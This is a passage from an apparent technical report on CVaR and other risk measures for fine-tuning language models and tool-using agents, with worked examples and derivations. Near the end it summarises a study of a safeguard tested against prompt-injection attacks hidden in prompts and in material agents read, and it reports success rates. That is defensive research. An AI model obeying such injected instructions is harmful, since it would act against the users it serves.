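| 10 | 10 | 7 | bet | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 47 | bet | 3 |

The maximum is 3, and the policy that attains it correctly takes the bet. The agent also stays consistent if it commits to b = 10 rather than to "the worst half", because the bet still has the smaller shortfall after heads. Bäuerle and Ott point out that a decision maker who fixes the threshold instead of α can skip the outer search and follow a time-consistent plan.

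The last column also shows why the outer search is difficult. The expression is flat between 0 and 4 and then rises, so a search that starts at b = 2 and looks only nearby finds nothing better. Alternating between choosing b and choosing the policy can also fail. At b = 2, the best policy takes the sure 0. That policy's value at risk is 0, and at b = 0 the sure option is again the best, so the procedure stops at a CVaR of 0 even though 3 is achievable. Bäuerle and Ott note that the function in the outer search generally lacks the convexity that would rule out such failures, and that evaluating it at a single threshold requires solving a full decision problem.

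They illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and chooses a stake before each of five games, each won with probability 0.8. Staking everything every time gives the highest average, about 52, but ends in ruin two times out of three. At α = 0.025, the optimal policy is never to bet, which keeps the 5. At α of about 0.51, it is to bet moderately. In 100,000 simulated runs, the worst 51% of outcomes under this moderate policy averaged about 12, compared with 0 for the all-in strategy.

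The enlarged state has practical drawbacks. The threshold is a real number with no natural bounds, and the learner receives no signal until the run ends. Lim and Malik (2022) add in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that a learner may have to experience the same transition many times under different thresholds. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) addresses the delayed signal by spreading the reward over the individual steps.

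### Adding a risk level to the state

A different enlargement starts from another way of writing CVaR, as the lowest average return that an adversary can force by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. For policy A at α = 0.01, the adversary raises the probability of the −100 from 0.001 to 0.1, and the average becomes 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, as before. CVaR at the 1% level can thus also serve as a guarantee on the average return when failures are up to 100 times as frequent as estimated.

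Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this reading to sequences. The adversary now changes the probabilities at each step, and the product of the multipliers along any run may not exceed 1/α. If it uses up the budget early, it has none left for later. For a fixed policy, and leaving out intermediate rewards, this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R\mid s)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(R\mid s'),$$

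where each multiplier ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α. The risk level changes from α to αξ(s′) along the way. In the coin game, the adversary doubles the probability of heads, and the level after heads becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the plain average, so the bet is worth 3. The agent that changed its mind after heads went wrong by applying a level of 0.5 where the correct level was 1.

Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a Bellman equation for finding the best policy, where each state is paired with a current risk level. The approach was attractive because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a program can cover the range with a grid, and because one computation appeared to give the optimal policy for every α. They claimed to have proved that the method finds the optimum, and many later algorithms built on it.

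The claim was wrong. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small counterexample with α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In one, the agent always receives 10. In the other, it chooses between a gamble, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a sure 0. The table gives the average return after the adversary has shifted a certain total probability to the state with the choice:

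| Probability the adversary gives to the state with the choice | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest value the adversary can force on it, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the sure option, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The Bellman equation instead takes the value of the better action for each choice by the adversary, then the minimum over those choices. This gives 4, which no policy attains. In effect, the agent sees the adversary's move before it acts, although a real policy must use the same action against every possible move.

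The error comes from swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum, so a finer grid of risk levels does not help. The threshold method avoids the error because both of its optimisations are maximisations. Hau and colleagues also confirm that the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for years. A similar decomposition for value at risk does work for optimisation.

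Later analysis makes the flaw look more serious. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value computed for a policy that depends on the running risk level is never lower than the policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the dangerous direction for a safety method. They also prove that a single policy that depends only on the state and the running risk level can't always be optimal for every starting risk level. In a three-action version of the counterexample, agents that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

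Godbout and Durand advise training a policy for a chosen risk level instead. Their result does not rule out the approach of Liu and colleagues, who train one language model for a range of risk levels. That model receives the original α as input throughout, so its output can differ between the three cases.

### Nested risk

Another way out is to change the objective so that it fits the Bellman equation. Nested CVaR, also known as dynamic CVaR, applies the risk measure again at every step:

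$$D_\alpha(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\,D_\alpha(s',a')\,\big].$$

In the coin game, the bet is worth −4 after heads and the sure option 0, so the agent plans to take the sure option and has no reason to change this plan later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones in this way. The recursion is a contraction when γ < 1, so repeated updates converge to the nested optimum.

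However, nested CVaR measures a different quantity from static CVaR. Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a sequence by at most 1/α over the whole run, whereas under nested CVaR it can apply a multiplier of up to 1/α at every step. With ten random steps and α = 0.5, the adversary can make a sequence of bad luck up to 1,024 times as likely under nested CVaR, compared with twice as likely under static CVaR. Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative for this reason. The gap grows with the number of random steps, which matters for long texts.

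Nested CVaR can, however, be less cautious than static CVaR, and Lim and Malik give an example where it is too optimistic. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it passes two tests in a row and 0 otherwise, with probability 0.8 of passing each test, and α = 0.5. It fails overall with probability 0.36, so the static CVaR is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. For the second test alone, the worst half of outcomes contains failures with probability 0.2 and passes with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Applying CVaR again at the first test gives a nested value of 0.3 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.36. The nested value is higher because, given a pass at the first test, static CVaR weights a failure at the second at about 2.7 times its normal probability, while nested CVaR caps this multiplier at 2.

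Nested CVaR also can't be described as simply as static CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that nested measures have Bellman equations, but static ones are often easier to interpret. Nested risk is easier to compute, but its level of caution is hard to state in advance and depends on how the task divides into steps.

### Entropic risk

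Entropic risk has both properties, because applying it at every step gives the same result as applying it once to the total. For a risk-aversion parameter κ > 0, it is

$$\rho_\kappa(R)=-\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa R}\big].$$

The exponential gives bad returns a much larger weight than good ones. For small κ, the measure is approximately the mean minus κ/2 times the variance, and it approaches the mean as κ goes to zero. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, write out the recursion. In the present notation, for undiscounted rewards,

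$$V(s)=-\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa\,(r+V(s'))}\big].$$

It works because the exponential of a sum is a product. The reward already collected becomes a constant factor that multiplies every option equally, so it cannot change their ranking, and the agent doesn't need to remember a threshold.

In the coin game with κ = 0.1, the bet is worth 0.73 after heads, and the sure option is worth 0. From the start, the plan to bet is worth 7.66 and the cautious plan 6.93. With κ = 0.5, the cautious choice is worth more at both points. The preference depends on κ, but for a given κ it is the same at the start as after heads.

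Entropic risk has no parameter like α that selects a fraction of outcomes, and the effect of κ depends on the scale of the rewards. At κ = 0.01, policy A has a value of about 0.83 and beats policy B, which always earns 0.8. At κ = 0.1, A has a value of about −31. A developer who trusts the reward scale might want this sensitivity to severity, but an error in the score for a rare disaster changes the result exponentially.

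The exponentials also cause numerical problems. At κ = 1, a return of −100 produces a term of about 10⁴³, beyond the range of single-precision numbers. Granados and Pacheco demonstrate the instability on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. A critic that directly learned the exponentiated return led to optimal policies at only one of four settings of the risk parameter. A version that learned the logarithm, with normalised and clipped gradients, succeeded at all four.

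Entropic value at risk is closely related to entropic risk but, unlike it, uses a level α. It is calculated by adding (log α)/κ to the entropic risk and maximizing over κ. This maximization breaks the simple recursion. Hau and colleagues show that a published risk-level decomposition for entropic value at risk gives wrong values even for a fixed policy, and that a corrected one still fails when used to find the best policy.

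### Greedy choices from a learned return distribution

Dabney and colleagues proposed IQN along with a greedy rule that takes the action with the highest predicted CVaR in each state. Several later methods adopted this rule. In the coin game, it picks the sure 0 after heads and misses the static optimum of 3.

One might guess that the rule at least optimises nested CVaR. Lim and Malik prove that in general it optimises neither. The numbers below fit their construction. At α = 0.5, a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.4, and after a miss the agent may get another try at the same odds. With both tries, it ends with nothing with probability 0.36, so the static CVaR is 0.28. The alternative is a sure 0.1, which the agent can take either before the first try or only after a miss, depending on the version of the game:

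| When the agent can take the sure 0.1 | Static optimum | Nested optimum | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first try | gamble | sure 0.1 | gamble |
| After a miss | gamble | sure 0.1 | sure 0.1 |

Before the first try, the critic computes a CVaR of 0.28 from the full distribution over both tries. Nested CVaR has already reduced the second try to 0, so it values the whole gamble at 0. After a miss, the greedy rule computes a CVaR of 0 for the remaining try alone and takes the sure 0.1, which lowers the CVaR of the whole run from 0.28 to 0.1. The critic's predictions can all be exact in both versions, so better distributional learning would not fix this. The selection rule does not account for the chance of winning on the first try, which is the reason the second gamble was worth taking.

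The correction by Lim and Malik combines the distributional critic with Bäuerle and Ott's threshold:

1. In the starting state, take the action with the highest CVaR, and set b to the α-quantile of its predicted return.
2. After each reward r, replace b by (b − r)/γ.
3. In every later state, take the action whose predicted return has the smallest average shortfall below b.

In the game with the choice after a miss, a critic that has learned the optimal policy gives b = 1. The average shortfall is then 0.6 for the second try and 0.9 for the sure option, so the agent correctly gambles. During training, the same rule chooses the next action in the distributional Bellman update, and each stored transition includes its threshold. The rest of the algorithm is standard quantile learning.

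The theory behind the correction assumes a unique optimal policy whose actions depend only on the current state. Otherwise, the agent's later behavior, and therefore the return after an action, can depend on the threshold, and a single stored distribution per action cannot represent the returns for every threshold. Lim and Malik also leave open whether training converges, although their algorithm found the optimum on the simple problems they tried.

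In the gamble, this could go wrong if the critic's current prediction is based on the agent taking the sure 0.1 after a miss. The threshold b then starts at 0.1, where the sure option has no shortfall, so the rule selects that option again and confirms the prediction.

The experiments favour the corrected rule. In a task with three successive choices between a risky reward and a steadier, slightly lower one, the best policy that depends only on the state switches to the steadier reward when α falls below about 0.62. The greedy rule switches at the last choice when α falls below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards from earlier steps. Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using prices simulated from ten large US companies. The corrected rule achieved a better CVaR than the greedy one on both simulated and real test prices, with a larger gap at low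 α. On the Atari game Asterix, at α = 0.25, the greedy rule had a worse mean and CVaR than ordinary risk-neutral training. That comparison used only three training runs, and the worst 25% of outcomes is a much broader set than the rare failures that matter for language models.

Later work still optimises static risk with a distributional critic but widens the choice of risk measure. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all quantiles with the largest weights on the worst. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst fraction α equally and ignores the rest. Other weights let a developer penalise the tail while still giving some credit for ordinary performance. The method outperformed earlier risk-neutral and risk-sensitive distributional algorithms in a range of tests. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) optimises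 the same objective with an actor-critic method and repeats Lim and Malik's warning about applying a fixed risk measure at every step.

Many practitioners avoid the recursion by sampling whole runs and estimating the gradient of static CVaR from their final returns, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes as a common approach. Most such methods search only among policies that depend only on the current state. The coin game with its two possible payoffs for tails shows that training must compare complete runs from the start, because the heads state alone does not determine the right action.

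## How token-by-token generation changes both methods

The coin game is hard because chance acts between the agent's decisions. In ordinary text generation, no chance events occur between the model's decisions, and the only reward is the score R at the end. These conditions simplify both distributional learning and CVaR, and risk aversion matters in fewer situations than one might expect.

### Sampled completions as training labels

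Write sa for the prefix s with the token a appended, and Z(s) for the return from s. With no reward before the end and no discounting, the distributional Bellman equation reduces to

$$P\big(Z(s)\le z\big)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P\big(Z(sa)\le z\big).$$

The return distribution at a prefix is a mixture of the distributions at its continuations, weighted by the model's own token probabilities. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sure" 98% of the time and then always earns 1. Otherwise it opens with "Well", and then earns −100 5% of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The whole answer therefore earns −100 with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which is policy A from the earlier examples. CVaR can't be averaged across branches in the same way. At α = 0.01, the CVaRs of the two branches are 1 and −100, with a weighted average of −1.02, but the CVaR of the whole answer is −9.1.

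The score R of a sampled completion is a draw from the return distribution at every prefix. A 500-token completion therefore supplies 500 training examples, all labeled R, and a critic can learn from them by supervised learning. If the critic predicts probabilities for fixed bins, as C51 does, each label falls into one bin, so there is no need to shift the bins or split probability between them. Bootstrapping, which trains a critic on its own prediction for the next state, becomes optional, and Zhou and colleagues don't use it.

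In any task that ends, the final scores of complete runs can serve as training labels, but two features of text make them more attractive than bootstrapped labels. First, a program can return to any prefix and sample more continuations using only extra computation. Second, without discounting, bootstrapping loses its usual convergence guarantee, because the proof relies on a discount factor below 1 to shrink errors. Repeated one-step updates still reach the right answer, since every completion ends, but the final score moves back only one token per round of updates, so it takes 500 rounds to reach the start of a 500-token completion.

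The 500 examples from one completion all share one outcome, so a one-in-a-thousand failure still appears in the critic's training data only about once per thousand completions. The labels also describe the policy that generated the completions, so they go out of date as training changes that policy. Bootstrapping can reduce noise in the labels by combining evidence from many similar prefixes, but it also passes on the critic's own errors.

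### A threshold that never moves

Bäuerle and Ott optimised static CVaR by adding the remaining threshold to the state. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. They proved that risk-neutral reinforcement learning on this enlarged state finds the optimum if training starts from the right initial threshold, b.

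The simplification for text, derived here, is immediate. The remaining threshold changes only when a reward arrives. Every reward before the last is zero, so it stays at b from the first token to the last. For a fixed b, CVaR optimisation is ordinary reinforcement learning on the transformed reward

$$R_b=b-\frac{(b-R)_+}{\alpha}.$$

A completion that scores at or above the threshold b receives a reward of b, and each point below b reduces the reward by 1/α points. With b = 1 and α = 0.01, scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 become rewards of 1, −49 and −199. The threshold doesn't have to be an extra input to the model, because b is the same at every token.

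PPO can train on this reward without modification. GRPO can too, but it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1/α, so the risk level affects the advantages only through the choice of b. The large penalties also make learning harder. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall from the optimum during training. This bound grows in proportion to 1/α, so at α = 0.01 it is 100 times the bound for the underlying risk-neutral algorithm.

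### When every risk level has the same optimum

For a single prompt with a fixed score for each completion and no KL penalty, the best policy at every α is to always write the highest-scoring completion. This report's proof is that CVaR is an average of possible scores, so it can't exceed the highest one, and a policy that always writes the highest-scoring completion reaches that limit at every α. Policy A, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, isn't optimal even for the plain average, because a policy that always earned 1 would have a higher one.

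This agrees with a more general result. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that for a fixed threshold, randomising between actions can't reduce the expected shortfall, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In most tasks, a deterministic policy still faces chance events in its environment. Godbout and Durand call the risk from these events external and the risk from a policy's own randomness internal. Writing an answer to one prompt involves only internal risk, so a deterministic policy removes all of the risk.

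Using several prompts does not by itself change the conclusion. A model that could write the best completion for each prompt would get the highest attainable score on every one, so no other policy could improve the CVaR of the pooled scores. But when one network has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, the risk level helps determine which prompts matter most. The risk level also matters when training is limited, because the choice is then between imperfect policies such as A and B.

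When rewards are uncertain, the best completion can depend on α. A request for the maximum dose of a medicine may come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Suppose a detailed answer earns 1 with probability 0.99 and −10 otherwise, while a guarded answer always earns 0.8. The detailed answer has the higher average, 0.89, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is −10, so the guarded answer is better by that measure. Training can use this difference only if the scores reflect the uncertainty. If the reward model gives the detailed answer a single score of 0.89, that answer has the higher CVaR too.

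### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes it costly to concentrate on one completion, so the optimal policy keeps some randomness and α matters again. Take the objective $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for one prompt, and replace the CVaR by its Rockafellar–Uryasev form. For a fixed b, the result is the standard penalised objective with $R_b$ in place of R, so its solution has the standard form:

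$$\pi_b(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-(b-R(x,y))_+/(\alpha\beta)}}{Z_b(x)}.$$

Here $Z_b(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy attains the value

$$F(b)=b+\beta\log Z_b(x),$$

so a search over the single number b completes the solution.

Liang and Yu (2026) published this result for diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps, in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*. Their objective mixes the average with CVaR, and the formula above puts all the weight on CVaR. The text version, derived here, only requires treating the tokens as the steps. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same structure to train flow models, a related kind of generative model. It first finds b from samples of the pretrained model, which can be collected once and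 reused, and then fine-tunes once on the reward $-(b-R)_+/\alpha$.

Transformed rewards also have a precedent in language models. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs go through a further selection step, such as an attacker sampling N completions and keeping the worst. It proves that the policy most likely to beat the reference model after such a step solves the standard penalised problem with some transformed reward. The exact transformation depends on the optimal policy, so the paper uses approximations. For CVaR, the only unknown in the transformation is b.

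### Three completions

Suppose the reference model can write three completions of a prompt, with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001 and rewards 1, 0.5 and −1. Let β = 1 and α = 0.01. The risk-neutral optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{R}$, which gives weights of about 2.444, 0.165 and 0.00037. Dividing these weights by their sum still leaves the worst completion with a probability of about 1 in 7,100.

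For CVaR, the search over b is easy. Between two neighbouring rewards, F is convex, so over a finite list of completions its maximum always lies at one of the rewards:

| Threshold b | Value F(b) |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.894 |

The best threshold is 1. The exponential factors are then 1 for the best completion, $e^{-50}$ for the middling one and $e^{-200}$ for the worst, so the policy writes the best completion practically every time.

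The middling completion disappears along with the harmful one because it would otherwise fill the tail. As long as it has a probability above 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes average at most 0.5. Removing it raises the CVaR to 1 and costs only about 0.11 in KL penalty. With a penalty ten times as heavy, this is no longer worthwhile. The best threshold falls to 0.5, and the policy keeps the middling completion at its reference probability while still suppressing the worst:

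| Objective | β | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.899 | 0.100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 0.937 | 0.063 | 1 in 7,100 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 1 | nearly 1 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Average | 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 1 in 1,200 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 in 3.3 billion |

The result for β = 1 does not require CVaR, because a developer could get exactly the same policy by keeping the average objective and reducing β from 1 to 0.01. When b equals the highest reward, every completion's factor is $e^{(R-b)/(\alpha\beta)}$, which is what the average objective would produce with a KL weight of αβ. CVaR differs from the average objective only when b lies below the highest reward, as in the last row. Completions that score at least b then keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and only those that score below b are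 made relatively less likely. No choice of β makes the average objective do this, because it always favours a reward of 1 over a reward of 0.5.

As in the coin game, a local search for b can get stuck. Starting from b = 0.5, the value drops to about 0.43 before rising to 0.894 at b = 1. Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty on b to make the search reliable. In the present notation, their general guarantee requires a penalty coefficient above $1/(4\beta\alpha^2)$, which is 2,500 for α = 0.01 and β = 1. With that coefficient, if the penalty is centred only 0.1 away from the best b, their bound on the resulting loss is about 12.5, more than the whole range of rewards in the example. At small α, evaluating F on a grid is safer, and it takes little compute because the same reference samples can be reused for every b.

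Those samples can give a good threshold without including the catastrophe. Leaving out the worst completion would change F(1) by only about 0.001, and the best b would still be 1. The policy update is much harder because it must lower the probability of a completion that training may never have sampled.

The formula also works token by token. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{-(b-R)_+/(\alpha\beta)}\,\big|\,sa\big],$$

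where the expectation is over completions that the reference model would write from the prefix sa. If a distributional critic has learned the reference model's return distribution at every prefix, this average is available for any b, α and β without further training. Liang and Yu use the corresponding formula for image generation. They leave the pretrained model unchanged and resample its intermediate steps, and report better tail scores than risk-neutral methods at a competitive average. The critic's estimate of the tail has to be accurate, however, because the exponential turns small errors in probability or score into large changes in the policy.

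When the tail is pooled over many prompts, the solution has the same form but uses a single b for all prompts, chosen to maximise b plus β times the average of $\log Z_b(x)$. If all of a prompt's completions score at least b, they keep their reference probabilities.

### A penalty inside the CVaR

The position of the KL penalty changes these results completely. Liu and colleagues first subtract it from each completion's score and then take the CVaR of

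$$G=R-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and they describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues in the same way. In practice the charge arrives token by token, as Chaudhary and colleagues write it, so the remaining threshold does move during a completion. This is a minor complication because the prefix records every token so far, and the training program can add up the charges.

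The more serious consequence, derived here, is that the exact optimum no longer depends on α. The average of G is the standard penalised objective, which is at most β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the normaliser of the risk-neutral optimum. CVaR never exceeds the average, so the CVaR of G has the same upper bound. The risk-neutral optimum reaches this bound at every α because it gives every completion the same G. In the three-completion example with β = 1, G is 0.959 for all three. The harmful completion's reward is 1.96 below that, but the penalty term adds 1.96 back because the completion is less likely than under the reference model. Its probability therefore stays at 1 in 7,100 for every α. The same policy is also optimal when the tail is pooled over prompts.

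Liu and colleagues nevertheless find that models trained at different risk levels behave differently. If their objective is exactly as written, those differences must come from training that stops short of the optimum or from a network that can't represent it. The differences can still be useful, since all real training is incomplete. But a developer who expects a smaller α to reduce the final probability of a catastrophe, however long training lasts, should keep the KL penalty outside the CVaR.

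### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many training tasks give only two scores, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probability of success from some prefix is p, the mean return is also p, and this determines the whole distribution. A distributional critic then provides no more information than an ordinary one.

CVaR also reduces to a function of p. If failures have a probability of at least α, they fill the tail and the CVaR is 0. If not, the tail contains all the failures, with probability 1 − p, and successes make up the rest. In both cases

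$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At α = 0.01, a success rate of p = 0.999 gives a CVaR of 0.9, and any rate up to 0.99 gives 0. Raising p never lowers the CVaR, so on a single prompt it never ranks a less reliable policy above a more reliable one. Pooling over prompts gives the same formula with the average success rate in place of p.

Averaging the CVaR of each prompt does change the relative importance of prompts, but in an unhelpful direction. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several common algorithms maximise the average over questions of some function h(p). Plain policy-gradient training uses h(p) = p. Sampling until a correct answer appears and then training on it corresponds roughly to log p, and GRPO roughly to arcsin √p. The slope of h is the weight that training gives to an improvement on a question,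 and CVaR fits into the same comparison:

| Method | Weight at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.98 | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on correct samples | 2 | 1.02 | 1.001 |
| GRPO | 1 | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| Per-prompt CVaR, α = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Per-prompt CVaR puts all the weight on questions the model almost always answers correctly, and none on questions it fails more than 1% of the time.

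The exact solution with a KL penalty shows the same behaviour. The best b is now either 0, which leaves the reference model unchanged, or 1. At small α, it is 1 only if the reference model's success rate exceeds about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 37% for β = 1. With the same β, on a prompt with a success rate of 30%, the average objective would raise the rate to 54%, whereas CVaR leaves it at 30%. Removing only some of the failures would leave the CVaR at 0, and removing nearly all of them would incur a KL penalty larger than the gain in CVaR, which is at most 1 point.

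*RiskPO* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping several questions into a bundle and adding up the scores. The bundle score can take many values, so its distribution depends on more than the mean. For example, success rates of 1 and 0.5 on two questions give the same average total as two rates of 0.75, but only the second pair can total 0, which happens one time in sixteen. RiskPO gives every answer in a bundle the same advantage, based on a risk measure that emphasises the lower tail of bundle scores. This can direct training towards weak spots in mathematics, but graded scores are a more direct approach for safety. If labels record only whether a completion was harmful, an insult and encouragement to commit suicide get the same label, and no risk measure can separate them.

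### Agents that use tools and talk to people

A language model often works as an agent that runs commands, searches the web or holds a long conversation. The text then includes tool results and replies that the model did not generate. *Turn-PPO* (2025) models such a task as a decision process where each action is a whole response and the state is the full history of the interaction. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes conversations similarly, with the next state depending on a reply sampled from another model that plays the user. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) instead assumes deterministic transitions, as in ordinary text generation. That assumption is reasonable for a command that always gives the same output, but less so for a live website or a person.

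With random transitions, the best policy can depend on α even without a KL penalty, limits on training or uncertainty in the scores. Suppose an agent is tidying a database. A quick command usually earns 1, but one time in a thousand it destroys the data and earns −100. Making a backup first always earns 0.8. These returns match those of policies A and B. More training could remove A's failures in ordinary text, but here the failures come from the tool, so the agent can avoid them only by choosing the backup. An agent that recalculates CVaR after each tool result can also abandon a good plan, as in the coin game.

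Part of the simplification still holds. For a fixed b, an agent can still maximise the average of $R_b$ with an ordinary algorithm, because Wang and colleagues' reduction allows random transitions. Rewards or costs that arrive along the way change the remaining threshold, but the agent can calculate it as long as the transcript shows those rewards and costs.

The closed-form optimum no longer holds when a tool produces some of the tokens, because it assumes that the policy controls all of them. If the reference model chooses the quick command and the backup equally often, with α = 0.01 and β = 1, the best threshold is 0.8. A failure falls 100.8 points below it, so the average penalty for the quick command is 0.001 × 100.8/0.01 = 10.08. The correct policy multiplies the command's odds by $e^{-10.08}$ and chooses it about once in 24,000 tasks. The token-by-token formula for text averages the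 exponential factor over the tool's possible results. That factor is 1 for a success and practically 0 for a failure, so its average is 0.999 and the quick command keeps a probability of about 50%. In effect, the formula assumes that the model can run the command and then choose a result in which nothing goes wrong. A developer who trained a critic on agent transcripts and used it with this formula would barely reduce the probability of the dangerous action.

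The correct calculation must average over tool results before taking the exponential, and repeat this at every turn. This brings back the step-by-step recursion and makes bootstrapping more useful, but simple reference samples are no longer enough to choose b. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which steps deserve credit for the result), reports that sampling continuations from each step is impractical for agents because it means running the environment again, with new sandboxes and real calls to outside services.

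Unreliable tools affect which runs enter the tail. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) points out that when tools are very noisy, the final reward alone is a poor guide to whether the agent acted well. CVaR makes this worse because the worst 1% of runs may be mostly ones where the agent made good decisions but had bad luck. Training on those runs alone would discourage those decisions, unless the method also counted how often they had worked in other runs.

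In recent work on controlling such risks in agents, Belaire and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train critics to select among its guesses about what the user wants. One critic learns the expected future reward by bootstrapping from turn to turn. Another accumulates the gap between each guess's reward and the lowest reward among the guesses sampled at that turn, and the selection rule penalises a large gap. This guards against misjudging the user's intent, but it uses the worst case within each turn rather than the tail of outcomes for the whole conversation.

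*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that runs alongside the agent. It starts with a budget of permitted risk and subtracts a cost for every step, much as the remaining threshold changes in CVaR optimisation. Fixed rules and a language model together determine the cost. Before each step, the safeguard samples possible outcomes and computes a weighted average of the highest costs, with a cut-off that corresponds to α of about 0.05. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the safeguard rejects the step and requests another. After repeated failures, it stops the task with a safe default reply.

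Pan and colleagues tested the safeguard on simulated attacks against agents based on four language models. Attacks that placed malicious instructions directly in the user's prompt succeeded 77% of the time without the safeguard and 45% with it. When the instructions were hidden in material the agent read, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Performance without attacks did not decline. The focus on high costs seems to matter, since direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 48% of the time under the full method and 78% when the average replaced the tail measure.

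In these tests, attacks still succeed 30% or 45% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. The safeguard checks only the tail of the next step's cost, so many steps can each pass while the chance that at least one exceeds the budget grows over the task. Because the method never changes the model's weights, its results don't show whether training an agent on static CVaR would make it safer.

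## Distributional value learning applied to language models

Q♯, a method from Zhou and colleagues, leaves the reference language model's weights unchanged. A second, smaller network learns the distribution of scores the reference model gets when it continues from each prefix, and its predictions shift the next-token probabilities during generation. Most other work in this area keeps PPO and gives it a distributional critic. In both cases, the effect on rare failures depends on which feature of the learned distribution influences the choice of tokens.

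### From a return distribution to a policy

The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by $e^{R/\beta}$. Summing these weighted probabilities over all completions that continue the prefix s with the token a gives the optimal probability of that token:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid sa\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big]}.$$

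Q♯ is based on this theorem, which Zhou and colleagues credit to earlier work. Both averages are over completions sampled from the reference model, not from the optimal policy. A critic that correctly predicts the reference model's return distribution after every prefix is therefore enough to compute the optimal policy, without any Bellman update. Like the closed-form CVaR optimum, the theorem does not cover agents whose tools return unpredictable results.

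Q♯ learns the distribution in rounds:

1. The current guided policy writes the start of an answer, up to a randomly chosen token. In the first round, this policy is simply the reference model.
2. The reference model writes the rest, and a checker or reward model scores the finished answer.
3. Every prefix from the switching point onwards enters the dataset with that score as its label.
4. The critic trains on all the data so far. For pass-or-fail scores it predicts one probability, and for graded scores it predicts a probability for each of a set of bins, as C51 does.
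5. The new critic defines a new guided policy, and the next round begins.

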